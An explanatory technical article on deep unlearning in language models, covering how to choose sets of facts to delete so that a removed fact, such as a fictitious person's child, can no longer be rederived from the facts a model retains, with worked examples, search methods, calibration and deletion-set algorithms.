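# Finding deletion sets that stop a language model from rederiving an unlearned fact

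## Why deleting one fact may not remove it

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it loses particular information and keeps the rest of what it learned. In a large language model, which generates text and stores many facts in its numerical weights, the target is often a single fact, but users can sometimes work out a deleted fact from those that remain. Suppose a model holds three facts about a fictitious family: Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, Camila's husband is Xavier Ross, and Wyatt's father is Xavier. An engineer removes the first fact. The model no longer names Wyatt when a user asks who Camila's child is, but it still names Xavier as Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, and the user can infer the deleted fact from those two answers.

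The example comes from the October 2024 paper that introduced this problem under the name deep unlearning. In deep unlearning, the target fact must no longer follow from the facts the model keeps. This usually means deleting other facts as well, most of them true and none of them part of the original request. Choosing these facts is hard because deleting too few lets the model rederive the target, and every unnecessary deletion removes knowledge that the model should have kept.

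### What unlearning is for

Developers may want to remove information from a trained model because a person demands the deletion of private details under data protection law, or because a publisher objects to the model reproducing a novel. They may also want to remove knowledge that could help someone do harm, such as knowledge of pathogens. Retraining the model from scratch without the unwanted text would solve the problem, but this is usually too expensive for a large model, so engineers modify the existing one.

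Current unlearning tests reflect these motives. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* divides them into two groups. The first group targets knowledge that a model learned in its original training, such as the Harry Potter novels, hazardous information, prominent people or lesser-known historical facts. Tests in the second group teach a model new material, often invented authors or synthetic novels, and then try to remove it, so researchers can compare the result with a model that never saw the material.

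The importance of preventing a model from rederiving a fact depends on why the fact is being deleted. Copyright protects the wording of a text and not the facts in it, so a publisher has little reason to worry about the Flores problem. For a privacy request, preventing rederivation is nearly the whole purpose. Camila gains nothing if the model won't name her child but will name her husband and confirm that he is Wyatt's father. Hazardous knowledge is harder to handle because the premises may be ordinary chemistry or biology that many people need, and deleting them could do more harm than good.

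### How the usual methods work

Most methods start from a forget set, a list of examples whose content the model should lose. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text, on the forget set. Each further step also removes some of the model's other knowledge. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the answers in the forget set as bad examples and lowers their likelihood relative to a frozen copy of the original model, which limits how far the new model drifts. Its variant SimNPO drops the frozen copy and uses the log probability of an answer, adjusted for the answer's length.

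The task vector method first trains a copy of the model on the target until the copy overfits. It then takes the difference between the copy's weights and the original weights, and subtracts a multiple of that difference from the original. The "Who's Harry Potter" method also uses an overfitted copy, but it compares the two models' next-word probabilities instead of their weights. It lowers the probability of any word to which the copy gives a higher probability than the original does.

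While unlearning the forget set, an engineer can also train the model normally on a retain set, a collection of examples whose content the model should keep. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, run gradient ascent and NPO with and without a retain set.

None of these methods determines which facts belong in the forget set. If the set contains only the fact about Camila and Wyatt, even a perfect method leaves the other two facts in place. Finding a deletion set means finding the right facts to put in the forget set, which any of the methods above can then delete, well or badly.

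### Facts, rules and what follows from them

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, for example (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross). The triples that a model holds before unlearning make up its knowledge base, K. A rule states that certain triples together imply another, and R stands for the set of all the rules. The rule at work in the Flores family is:

(X, husband, Z) and (Y, father, Z) imply (X, child, Y)

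where X, Y and Z can be any people. Now apply every rule to K wherever it fits, add the results to the set, and repeat with the enlarged set until nothing new appears. The outcome is the deductive closure of K, written Ω(K, R): everything that follows from K, including K itself. With a finite number of names and relations the procedure always ends, because rules of this kind only recombine names that are already there.

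Let k be the target fact and U the set of facts that the engineer deletes, so that K \ U is what remains. The unlearning is deep when

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

that is, when the target is neither among the remaining facts nor derivable from them. A set U with this property is a deletion set. The unlearning is superficial when k has gone from K \ U and yet still lies in the closure of K \ U. Deleting only the fact about the child is superficial: the facts about the husband and the father remain, and one application of the rule gives the child back. Deleting the child and the husband is deep, as long as no other fact or rule leads back to either of them.

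If the model holds the target fact, every deletion set must contain it, because a closure includes the facts it starts from. Superficial unlearning is therefore a necessary part of deep unlearning. Deleting more facts can never bring the target back, because removing premises never adds conclusions. Even wiping the entire knowledge base would satisfy the condition for deep unlearning, so judging whether a deletion was sensible also requires some account of what the model lost.

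A support is a set of facts the model holds that together yield the target, with all of them needed to do so. In the Flores family, the facts about the husband and the father form a support. The target is also a support for itself while the model holds it. A deletion set must include at least one fact from every support, because any intact support can restore the target.

Many supports form a chain from the target's subject to its object, called a supporting path. For example, Camila leads to her husband Xavier, and Xavier leads to Wyatt. Wang and colleagues use the Weasley family from the Harry Potter novels. A model that no longer recalls that Ron and Ginny are siblings may still retain the fact that Arthur is the father of both. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that doesn't involve families: Paris and France can be connected through the Élysée Palace,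 because Paris hosts the palace and the palace is the seat of the French government.

The word "deductive" implies more certainty than most everyday rules provide. The rule about husbands and fathers gives a false conclusion if Xavier had Wyatt with another woman. Another example from Wei and colleagues has the same weakness. A model that has lost the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano may still retain the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. A reader will correctly conclude from these that Mount Fuji is a volcano, but the conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because meteorites also form craters.

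A fact can also be inferred from separate pieces of evidence that do not form a chain. For example, reports that a woman oversees a company's operations, attends its board meetings and signs executive decisions may together make it apparent that she is its chief executive, although each report only adds some weight and none is conclusive. Fixed rules handle such cases poorly, which is Wei and colleagues' main objection to defining unlearning by strict deduction. Their own definition replaces the rules with a judge that stands for a strong adversary, in practice a human expert or a capable language model. G denotes the facts that the model retains after unlearning, each with the model's confidence in it, and f(G, k) is a score of how strongly the judge can infer the target k from G. The target counts as unlearned to degree γ if f(G, k) ≤ γ.

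Wang and colleagues stay closer to the idea of a path but also allow for degrees of belief. They measure belief by calibrated confidence, which is the model's answer probability rescaled to match how often the answer is right. Because an inference along a path needs every fact on it, the path's confidence is the lowest confidence among its facts. If a model holds Camila's marriage with confidence 0.9 and Wyatt's paternity with confidence 0.2, the path through Xavier has confidence 0.2. Deep unlearning requires the target and every supporting path considered to have confidence at or below a chosen threshold. Superficial unlearning is the special case in which no paths are considered, so only the target's own confidence counts.

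These definitions can give different results. In the case of the chief executive, each report on its own may be too weak to count as a supporting path, so a method that examines paths one at a time may find nothing to cut, while a judge who sees all the reports together has little doubt. One can prove results about the strict definition and, once K and R are fixed, check it exactly. The judge-based definition is closer to what a real adversary can do, but it is only as reliable as the judge.

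### Minimal and minimum deletion sets

Deleting every fact would count as success, so a deletion set should also contain nothing unnecessary. This can be defined in two ways that are easy to confuse. A deletion set is minimal if restoring any one fact makes the target derivable again. A minimum deletion set is the smallest possible one or, if facts are weighted, the one with the lowest total weight.

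One more fact in the Flores family is enough to separate them. Suppose that the model also holds that Xavier Ross's wife is Camila Flores, and that R contains a second rule, by which (Z, wife, X) implies (X, husband, Z). These are the options:

| Facts deleted | Facts that remain | Does the target follow? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| child | husband, father, wife | yes | superficial unlearning |
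| child, husband | father, wife | yes: the wife fact restores the husband fact | superficial unlearning |
| child, father | husband, wife | no | minimal and minimum deletion set |
| child, husband, wife | father | no | minimal deletion set, but not minimum |
| all four | none | no | deletion set, but not minimal |

The set of three facts is minimal, because restoring either the husband or the wife would let the model rederive the marriage and, together with the father, the child. Deleting the father instead of the husband and wife also works, and gives a smaller set. An engineer who starts with all four facts deleted and restores each one that is safe can end with either set, depending on the order she tries them in. She ends with three deletions if she tries the father first, and two if she tries the husband first.

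To check that a deletion set is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would also work, it is enough to restore each fact on its own and see whether the model can derive the target again. If a smaller part did work, restoring any one fact outside that part would leave the model with no more facts than the smaller deletion does, so it still couldn't derive the target. Showing that a set is minimum, meaning that no working set has fewer facts, requires comparing it with all the alternatives, either directly or through an argument that rules them out.

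The cheapest set need not be the smallest either. Wang and colleagues charge each supporting fact a price equal to the model's calibrated confidence in it, on the view that a firmly held fact is a greater loss than a shaky one. Suppose the model holds the father fact with confidence 0.9, the husband fact with 0.4 and the wife fact with 0.3. Deleting the father costs 0.9. Deleting both halves of the marriage costs 0.7, so the set of three facts is now the minimum. (The target has to go in either case and makes no difference to the comparison.)

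Confidence is a debatable measure of collateral loss, which is the true facts and abilities other than the target that the model loses through the deletion. Confidence reflects how firmly the model holds a fact, which may have little to do with how useful the fact is or how many others depend on it. Every deletion set in the Flores family causes some collateral loss, because the model loses either the fact of who Wyatt's father is or the fact of whom Camila married.

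### Reasoning by the model and extraction by a person

A deleted fact can be recovered in two ways. The model may derive it while answering a question, or a person may ask the model for each premise and derive it herself. The second way doesn't require the model to reason, so a person can learn who Camila's child is even from a small model that could never combine the marriage with the paternity, as long as it answers both questions correctly. A test that only checks whether the model derives the target won't detect the second kind of recovery.

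There is some evidence, though indirect, that a model can recover an unlearned fact by reasoning. In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) describe a person without giving the name and ask models that have supposedly unlearned that person to pick out another fact about the same person. For well-known people, unlearned reasoning models wrote out the "forgotten" identity in their reasoning traces, the working they produce before answering, in over 74% of cases. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) vary the logical form of the question. After unlearning by task vectors, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell by 63.5% on questions that follow a simple chain of facts, but by only 27.6% on questions that argue backwards, from the denial of a consequence to the denial of its premise.

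Both results show that failure on a direct question is poor evidence of forgetting, but they don't show that the model derived the target from other facts. For example, one of Qian and colleagues' chain questions asks on which continent Louis Joseph held citizenship, without mentioning France. A model that answers "Europe" may still store his French citizenship in a form that the direct question no longer brings out, or it may connect him with Europe in some other way. In the first case, unlearning has failed to remove the target, and no choice of supporting facts to delete would fix that.

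Qian and colleagues use the term "faithful unlearning" for removing a fact and its semantically connected variants while sparing unrelated knowledge. They distinguish it from deep unlearning, which concerns deduction from supporting facts that the model retains. Failures of the two are hard to tell apart in practice from a model's outputs, because in both cases the model produces the target fact again.

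The formal condition depends only on the retained facts and the rules, so it covers a person's reasoning as well as the model's, provided R is broad enough. If R describes only what a particular model can infer, it would leave out inferences that come easily to a person, who might then rederive the fact even after the computed deletion set is removed. Wei and colleagues account for this by making the strength of the judge explicit in their definition.

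The condition does not cover knowledge from outside the model. Suppose the engineer has deleted the child and the father, but a neighbour already knows that Xavier is Wyatt's father. He can still learn from the model that Xavier is Camila's husband, and then derive the target from the two facts. Had the engineer deleted the marriage instead, the neighbour would have learned nothing new. Two deletion sets that are equally good by the definition can therefore offer quite different protection, depending on which premises are already public. One could add the public facts to K and mark them as impossible to delete, but then some targets may have no deletion set.

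### The difference from knowledge editing

Deep unlearning is most closely related to knowledge editing, in which an engineer replaces a fact in a model with a new one, for example after a country elects a new president. Researchers in that field noticed early that facts depend on one another. If a model learns the new president's name but still names the predecessor's wife as the president's wife, the edit is incomplete. Researchers studying multi-hop knowledge editing therefore test whether a model uses the new fact when answering questions that need several facts in sequence.

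Wang and colleagues describe editing and deep unlearning as running in opposite directions. In editing, the engineer changes a premise and checks its consequences. In deep unlearning, she starts from the target fact and works back to the premises that would allow somebody to reconstruct it. The tasks also differ in how far the rules determine the result. When she edits Camila's husband from Xavier to another man, the new fact and the rules determine what the model should say about Camila's father-in-law. When she has to make the fact about Camila's child underivable, the rules establish only that the marriage and the paternity cannot both stay, not which should go.

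Some unlearning work also tests whether a model loses the consequences of a deleted fact. *Breaking Chains* (2024) removes single facts from a model and then tests it on questions that depend on a chain of facts. A model that has lost the name of Tesla's chief executive should also fail when asked where Tesla's chief executive was born. Here the deleted fact is a step towards the answer, whereas in the Flores family it is the conclusion. A model could pass this test and still let a user work out the chief executive's name from the company's history.

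## Finding the facts in a model that support the target

Before an engineer can choose a deletion set, she needs to know which facts the model holds. A language model contains no list of its facts, and in practice she can only check for a particular one by questioning the model. She can't ask about every possible fact. YAGO3-10, a public collection of facts drawn largely from Wikipedia, covers 123,182 entities and 37 relations. Combining every pair of entities with every relation would take more than 560 billion questions, and the answers would still miss any facts the model holds about entities outside the collection.

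Someone choosing a deletion set needs only the facts that support the target, but can't identify them without knowing some of what the model holds. Researchers have dealt with this by teaching the model a known set of facts, taking candidates from an outside source, or searching the model itself.

### Known facts and borrowed facts

The surest way to know which facts a model holds is to teach them to it. The researchers who introduced deep unlearning invented a network of families, gave each person a birth year, a birthplace and a job, and fine-tuned four existing models on this data. Because they had written both the facts and the rules, they could work out which facts implied others. The people were fictitious, so the models couldn't have learned about them anywhere else.

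The drawback is that a model may store facts learned through brief fine-tuning differently from facts it saw in thousands of documents during its original training. The list may also include supports that the model lacks because, as Wei and colleagues point out, a model can remain unsure of some facts even after fine-tuning on them.

To study facts from original training, Wei and colleagues take their candidates from YAGO3-10, starting with the entities within three links of the target's subject. For each entity and each relation, they ask the model whether the resulting triple is correct: "yes", "no" or "unknown". If the model answers "yes" with enough confidence, they keep the triple and continue from its object, up to a path length of three facts. Finally, they drop every triple that isn't on a path to the target's object.

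In this procedure the outside source supplies only the names and relations, so the combinations found in the model can be false. One model contained three false claims: that Mooresville, a town in North Carolina, is in Mecklenburg County, that Mecklenburg County is in the town of Pineville, and that Pineville is in Iredell County. Together they imply that Mooresville is in Iredell County, which is true. A support can therefore consist entirely of errors. Deleting these errors causes no collateral loss, since only true facts count towards it, but a method that weights facts by the model's confidence would still count their deletion as a loss.

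Wang and colleagues build their own collection of facts from the seven Harry Potter novels. They use GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract characters and relations, merge aliases such as Lily Evans and Lily Potter, and add relations that the text only implies. The resulting reference graph has 1,862 entities and 4,122 facts. For each model they test, they keep only the facts that the model recognises. A graph built from the novels will lack facts that a model learned from the films or fan websites.

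There is usually no existing graph for a private person, so an engineer would have to compile a file on Camila's relatives, which is the kind of information Camila wants removed. Wang and colleagues use their reference graph to choose targets and score the results, but they find the facts to delete by searching the model.

### Searching the model step by step

Wang and colleagues' method, Deep Unlearning via Minimum Inferential Cuts (DUMIC), searches for supporting paths, discards those that fail certain checks, and then selects the minimum-weight set of facts that cuts the remaining paths. The search starts at the target's subject and is breadth-first, extending every path by one fact before extending any by a second.

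Suppose the target is the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings. DUMIC first prompts the model for facts about Ron and collects the names in the answer, perhaps Harry, Hermione and Arthur. Any one answer contains only some of the relevant facts stored in the model, so DUMIC also looks for relevant names missing from the answer. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a new set of numbers representing the text. The Jacobian lens decodes the numbers from an intermediate layer into words, each with a probability. If "Molly" gets a high enough probability when the model writes "Arthur", DUMIC adds Molly to the candidates.

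Wang and colleagues apply the lens only where the model names the first three objects in its answer. At each of these places, they accept up to three new names with a probability of at least 0.0001. Many of the decoded words are meaningless fragments, so DUMIC filters and ranks them by probability, then resolves the selected ones into full names. It considers at most 50 candidates each time it extends a path, and gives names from the answer priority over names from the lens.

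DUMIC prompts the model to state whether each candidate has a relation to Ron and, if so, which one, because the appearance of a name doesn't establish that the model connects it to Ron by a specific relation. If the output is that Ron is Molly's son, DUMIC adds this fact to the path and continues from Molly. If the output gives no relation, DUMIC drops the candidate.

This check could introduce errors. When Wei and colleagues asked smaller models a similar question, giving them two entities and a list of relations to choose from, the models often made up relations. Wang and colleagues use larger models and test the facts again at a later stage, but a model that makes up a relation may confirm it when asked again.

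When a path can grow by only one more fact, that fact has to lead to Ginny, so DUMIC checks directly whether each entity it has reached is related to her. Wang and colleagues don't report the maximum path length they used, but if it were three facts, with 50 candidates at every step, the search could reach 2,500 entities after two steps. Checking each of them against Ginny would take 2,500 questions, whereas looking for 50 new candidates from each would take 125,000 relation checks.

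In a run with 200 targets, the search averaged 80.2 seconds per target on Qwen3.5-27B and 157.9 seconds on Gemma4-31B-Base, the two models in the study. Once DUMIC has collected the candidates around Harry for one target, it saves time by reusing them for the next. A request about someone unconnected to earlier targets would probably take longer.

### How much the search finds

Wang and colleagues compared the full search with a version that uses only the names in the model's answers. They also counted the supporting paths in their reference graph. "Retained" paths are those that survive the checks.

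| | Gemma4-31B-Base | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate paths, answers only | 1,018 | 2,407 |
| Candidate paths, with the lens | 2,632 | 3,343 |
| Retained paths, answers only | 828 | 2,218 |
| Retained paths, with the lens | 1,376 | 2,618 |
| Targets covered, answers only | 76% | 91% |
| Targets covered, with the lens | 93% | 96% |
| Retained paths in the reference graph | 2,794 | 3,197 |

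The lens increases the number of retained paths by 66% on Gemma and 18% on Qwen, but its candidates are less reliable than those from the answers. On Gemma, about a third of the additional paths survive the checks, compared with 81% of the paths that the search finds without the lens. The comparison doesn't establish that the lens is the best way to find more paths, because the version without it runs only once. Wang and colleagues note that repeating the search with varied answers would also find more paths and use more compute, but they don't measure how many more it would find.

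Path counts can exaggerate how much new knowledge a search has found. Ron and Ginny share five brothers, and a path between them can pass through one brother or two, which gives 25 paths of at most three facts. A search that misses Charlie finds only 16, so finding that one brother increases the count by more than half. The 66% gain on Gemma could likewise come from a fairly small number of new entities.

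Coverage is easier to interpret, but it is a weak test. It measures whether the search found supporting paths for a target, whereas a deletion set has to break every support, including those the search missed. The choice of targets also made high coverage easier to reach. Wang and colleagues chose the 100 facts with the most supporting paths in the reference graph, so the graph covers all of them by design, and a search has many chances to find at least one path for each. Coverage could be lower for facts with only one or two supports.

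With the lens, DUMIC retains about half as many paths as the reference graph contains on Gemma, and about four fifths as many on Qwen. Some of its paths may not be in the graph, so these ratios are upper bounds on the share of the graph's paths that it found. It missed at least 1,418 of the graph's paths on Gemma and 579 on Qwen. Some of these misses are harmless, because deleting a fact on a known path may also break a missed one, but others would leave the target derivable.

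### When a connection counts as support

Many paths connect the subject and object without supporting the target. For example, Ron is Harry's friend, and Harry marries Ginny, but these facts don't support the conclusion that Ron and Ginny are siblings. DUMIC therefore uses a large language model as a judge to decide whether the facts on each path jointly support the target. The judge is instructed to use only those facts.

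A judge that already knows the target fact may accept a weak path to it, and any recent large model has probably learned that Ron and Ginny are siblings. If the judge accepts a weak path, the engineer will delete facts that she could have kept. Wei and colleagues read their judge's explanations for 50 targets and found no case in which it used outside knowledge. This is reassuring, but a model's explanation may not include everything that influenced its decision, and many of the facts in YAGO3-10 are far more obscure than facts about the Weasley family. An engineer could reduce the risk by replacing the names with placeholders before the judge sees them.

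Judges also overlook valid inferences. In the Mooresville case, the judge concluded that the facts gave the target almost no support, while a human rater found the chain through Pineville and considered the support strong. This error is worse for deep unlearning than accepting a weak path, because the engineer leaves the chain in place and the model can still derive the target.

Even a judge that makes no mistakes needs a standard for how strong the support must be. In another example from Wei and colleagues, the target is the fact that Bridgewater Township, New Jersey, is in Somerset County. After unlearning, the model's confidence in this fact was too low to count as knowledge, but the model still affirmed that Bridgewater borders Bernardsville and that Bernardsville is in Somerset County. These two facts make the target likely but don't entail it, because neighbouring towns can be in different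 counties.

If support means entailment, the path through Bernardsville doesn't count, and the deletion set contains only the target when the model holds no other support. If making the target likely is enough to count as support, the engineer also has to delete either the fact about the border or the fact about Bernardsville's county.

The difference grows with the number of neighbours. Suppose the model knows of five neighbouring towns in Somerset County. Each town provides a separate path, and no two paths share a fact, so breaking all of them takes five deletions in addition to the target. The deletion set then has six facts instead of one, and with n such neighbours it would have n + 1.

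An intermediate standard might allow one or two neighbours to remain. As with the chief executive, applying it requires a judge that assesses all the evidence together, because a judge that assesses one path at a time will either accept all five or reject all five if they are equally strong.

The right standard depends on the purpose of the deletion. Wei and colleagues list rules of varying strength that could apply to YAGO3-10. Some are certain, such as the rule that if one person is married to another, the second is married to the first. Others are only usually right, such as the rule that an athlete lives where the athlete's team is based. Even a probable answer would help someone trying to find the athlete's home, so a privacy request seems to call for the looser standard. But then the engineer has to delete either the athlete's team, which may be the best-known fact about that person,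 or the team's location, which many other users may want to know.

Some evidence can't be removed by deleting triples. In the invented families, children take their father's surname. If the engineer deletes the fact that Xavier Ross is Wyatt Ross's father, the model still contains the fact that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross, and anyone who hears of Wyatt Ross can guess from the shared surname that Xavier is his father. The fixed rules don't use surnames, so the unlearning still counts as deep by the strict standard.

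### Checking what the model knows

A path that passes the judge matters only if the model holds all the facts on it. DUMIC tests this by turning each fact into a multiple-choice question with four answers and an "unknown" option. The fact passes if the model chooses the correct answer with enough confidence.

Wang and colleagues calibrate the model's confidence by temperature scaling. If zᵢ is the model's raw score for option i, the calibrated probability is

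qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T, the temperature, is a single number fitted for each model. A value above 1 makes the model less confident. Wang and colleagues fitted T on 200 true and 200 false triples and obtained 1.6 for Qwen and 1.3 for Gemma. If Qwen originally gives one option a probability of 95% and a single rival the other 5%, scaling lowers the 95% to about 86%.

They then used another 200 triples to measure the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. The error fell from 0.144 to 0.062 on Qwen, but only from 0.077 to 0.075 on Gemma, too small a change to mean much in a sample this small. Other models need the opposite correction. Wei and colleagues found that LLaMA3-8B-Instruct's confidence was much too low, and scaling reduced its error from 0.475 to 0.031.

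Temperature scaling never changes which option has the highest probability, so it can't correct a wrong answer. It affects which facts pass the confidence test and, later, the penalty DUMIC assigns to deleting them.

The test uses entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the options:

H = −Σᵢ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one answer, and rises as the probability spreads across others. With a limit of 1 bit, a correct answer can pass with a probability only slightly above 50%, while a limit of 0.5 bits requires at least 89%.

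The entropy limit, like the standard of support, changes the deletion set. In the Bridgewater example, the fact about the border had an entropy of 0.202 in the model before unlearning, and the fact about Bernardsville's county had an entropy of 0.455. At the limit of 1 bit that Wei and colleagues use, both facts pass and the path counts. At 0.25 bits the second fact fails, so the engineer has no reason to delete anything on that path, even though the model would still answer correctly if asked about Bernardsville. Wei and colleagues found that stricter limits made unlearning look more effective because they excluded uncertain facts that could still help someone infer the target.

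Multiple-choice questions can also give a wrong picture of which facts a model has stored. They include the correct answer, so a model may pick it even if it would never have produced it unprompted. The options can also give the answer away. If a question asks for Ginny Weasley's father and only one option has the surname Weasley, a correct answer is weak evidence that the model has stored the fact. A model may also fail a question about a fact it has stored because of the wording. Wei and colleagues tested many wordings on 740 true and false triples and chose a different one for each of their two models.

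Small error rates compound along a path. If the test detects 90% of the facts that a model holds, and its errors are independent, it detects all the facts on a three-fact path only 73% of the time. It would wrongly exclude the other 27% of paths, even though the model holds every fact on them.

### Supports outside the search

The limit on path length can leave a way to rederive the target even if the search makes no other mistakes. Suppose the search only finds paths of up to two facts, and Ron and Ginny have only two other siblings, Bill and Charlie. It finds one path through Bill and another through Charlie. The engineer breaks the first by deleting the fact that Ron and Bill are siblings, and the second by deleting the fact that Charlie and Ginny are. The model still holds that Ron is Charlie's sibling, Charlie is Bill's and Bill is Ginny's, so the target follows from these three facts.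 Deleting the facts that link Ron to Bill and to Charlie would have broken this longer path too, but a search limited to two facts gives the engineer no reason to prefer that choice.

DUMIC also sets a minimum path length, which Wang and colleagues don't specify. If the minimum is two facts, the search will skip single facts that express the target in other words. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a model that had unlearned that Alexander Morten played for the football club Wanderers still contained the fact that he worked there.

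The search can also miss the reverse of a fact. The relation check, as Wang and colleagues describe it, returns one fact for a pair of entities, so in the Flores family it might return the husband fact and omit the wife fact that restores it. The engineer can test the model for the reverse of every fact the search returns, and add those it holds to the list of supporting facts before choosing what to delete.

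## Building a minimal deletion set from known facts and rules

An engineer who has a full list of a model's facts and the rules that connect them can compute a deletion set without querying the model again. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024), which introduced deep unlearning, gives three algorithms for this. The first builds a deletion set through random choices, the second restores every fact it safely can, and the third repeats the process to collect different sets.

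All three work with rule instances. A rule instance is a rule with names in place of its variables, such as "Camila's husband is Xavier and Wyatt's father is Xavier, so Camila's child is Wyatt". The facts before the "so" are its premises.

### Generating a deletion set

The first algorithm keeps a deletion list, D, and a to-do list of facts that it still has to make underivable. At the start, both contain only the target k. It then proceeds as follows:

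1. Take a random fact off the to-do list.
2. Find every rule instance that yields this fact from premises in the closure Ω(K, R).
3. Go through these instances in random order. Skip an instance if one of its premises is already in D. Otherwise pick one of its premises at random and add it to both lists.
4. Return to step 1 until the to-do list is empty.
5. Output U, the facts in D that also belong to the knowledge base K.

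Step 3 adds each chosen premise to the to-do list because other facts may restore it, as the wife fact restores the husband fact. The algorithm then breaks every derivation of that premise and does the same for each fact it picks along the way. The process must end because the closure is finite and each fact can enter D only once.

DUMIC, the method of Wang and colleagues, has no equivalent of this recursion. It searches only for paths from the target's subject to its object, so it accounts for a rederivable premise only if it also finds the longer path through the rederivation.

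Step 2 uses the closure because a derivation can use a premise that the model doesn't hold. Suppose the model holds the wife fact but not the husband fact. The husband fact still follows from the wife fact, so if the algorithm picks the husband fact, it has to pick the wife fact too. Step 5 drops the husband fact from the output because the model doesn't hold it.

### Why the output is a deletion set

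By the start of step 5, every fact in D has been on the to-do list and gone through step 3, so each rule instance that yields it has at least one premise in D. Facts outside D therefore cannot combine to yield a fact inside D.

The set Ω(K, R) \ D contains the facts in the closure that are outside D. Applying the rules to these facts gives only facts in the same set, so the set is closed under the rules. It contains all the facts that remain after the deletion, K \ U, and therefore everything that follows from them. The target has been in D from the start, so it can't follow from K \ U, as deep unlearning requires.

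### Pruning in one pass

U may contain facts that didn't need deleting. The second algorithm goes through U in random order and restores each fact it can without making the target derivable. Wu and colleagues repeat this pass until it restores nothing.

One pass is enough, because a second would repeat the same tests and get the same results. Suppose the algorithm leaves a fact deleted because restoring it would bring back the target. During the rest of the pass, it may restore other facts, but it never deletes more. Adding facts never removes a conclusion, so restoring that fact at the end of the pass would still bring back the target.

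After one pass, then, no single fact can safely go back, and this is enough to make the set minimal. (The last step of the published proof places a fact inside the smaller of two nested sets and outside the larger one, which is impossible. The argument works with the two swapped.)

A deletion set remains a deletion set when more facts are added to it. Computer scientists call a property that sets keep in this way monotone, and finding a minimal set with a monotone property is a familiar problem in logic. *Computing Minimal Sets on Propositional Formulae I* (2014) proves monotonicity for several general forms of condition on logical formulas. *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm* (2020) explains a general algorithm for finding a minimal set, which also works when certain elements must be excluded. An engineer could therefore protect facts she is unwilling to delete, as long as deleting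 everything else would still make the target underivable.

### A worked example with six facts

Suppose the model holds these facts about the Flores family:

| Label | Fact |
|---|---|
| t | Camila's child is Wyatt (the target) |
| e | Wyatt's mother is Camila |
| a | Camila's husband is Xavier |
| d | Xavier's wife is Camila |
| b | Wyatt's father is Xavier |
| c | Xavier's child is Wyatt |

The rules are:

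- (Y, mother, X) implies (X, child, Y)
- (Y, father, X) implies (X, child, Y)
- (X, husband, Z) implies (Z, wife, X), and the other way round
- (X, husband, Z) and (Y, father, Z) imply (X, child, Y)

The algorithm starts with t. Two rule instances yield t, one from e alone and one from a and b together. Since e is the only premise of its instance, the algorithm must add it to D. From the other instance, it picks a or b with equal probability.

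If the algorithm picks b, it outputs {t, e, b}, because no rule here has a mother or father fact as its conclusion, so none can restore e or b. If it picks a, it then adds d, because d yields a. The fact a also yields d, but a is already in D, so the algorithm skips that instance and outputs {t, e, a, d}.

Pruning changes neither set. In {t, e, b}, restoring e gives the target through the rule about mothers, and restoring b gives the target because b and a together imply it. In {t, e, a, d}, restoring a gives the target for the same reason, and restoring d gives a, which then gives the target with b. Pruning cannot restore t.

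No other minimal deletion sets exist. Every deletion set must contain t and e and also make either a or b underivable. Making b underivable takes one deletion and making a underivable takes two, so one minimal set has three facts and the other has four. Neither set contains c, because no rule leads from c to the target.

### What a missing rule does

After the smaller deletion, the model still holds a, that Camila's husband is Xavier, and c, that Xavier's child is Wyatt. Most people would infer from these that Wyatt is Camila's child. The algorithm accepts {t, e, b} only because the rules don't include this inference. Suppose the engineer now adds it:

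(X, husband, Z) and (Z, child, Y) imply (X, child, Y)

The target now follows from a and c, so {t, e, b} is no longer a deletion set. The minimal sets are {t, e, a, d} and {t, e, b, c}. Deleting c without b would achieve nothing, because the rule about fathers would restore c. The smallest deletion set now has four facts instead of three, although the model hasn't changed.

With the larger rule set, pruning can also shrink D. Suppose the algorithm first picks c to break the instance with a and c, and then picks a to break the one with a and b. It has to add b, because b yields c, and d, because d yields a, so D contains all six facts. Pruning leaves {t, e, b, c} if it restores a or d first, and {t, e, a, d} if it restores b or c first. Across all the random choices, a run ends with {t, e, a, d} with probability 11/16 and with {t, e, b, c} with probability 5/16.

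The proof guarantees only that a deletion set blocks derivations that use the rules in R. The model could still infer the target some other way. Even in a small, artificial domain, it is easy to get the rules wrong. Wu and colleagues use 48 rules for family relationships and list ten as all the rules for concluding that one person is another's child. The list omits the rule about husbands and fathers from their own opening example. Unless some of the other 38 rules fill the gap, for example by deriving a child's mother from the father and his wife, the opening example wouldn't count as superficial unlearning.

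Two of the ten rules are also false as printed. Under one, if A's child is C and B's wife is C, then A's child is B, which makes a son-in-law a son. The other makes the same mistake with a daughter-in-law. They are most likely misprints of rules about the children of a person's husband or wife. False rules like these can lead to unnecessary deletions, whereas a missing rule can leave the target derivable.

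The method can also fail if facts are missing from the engineer's list. Wu and colleagues found that some real-world collections of facts list one country as another's neighbour but omit the reverse. If the engineer's list omits d in the same way and the algorithm picks a, step 5 discards d. Because d stays in the model, the model can use it to rederive a, and then the target.

The engineer can guard against this by giving the algorithms the closure Ω(K, R) instead of K. Since d follows from a, the closure includes d, and the algorithms will treat it as a fact to delete. The resulting set works for any model whose facts all lie within that closure, even if the engineer failed to list some of them. It doesn't protect against a fact that the model holds but the rules can't derive from her list.

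### How many deletion sets there are

Wu and colleagues need many minimal deletion sets for each target because they score an unlearning method against the set it comes closest to fully deleting. Their third algorithm repeats generation and pruning with different random seeds and keeps every distinct result. On their invented families, it found 6 to 17 minimal sets for more than half of the facts. They also report that removing a single fact can require more than 10 deletions.

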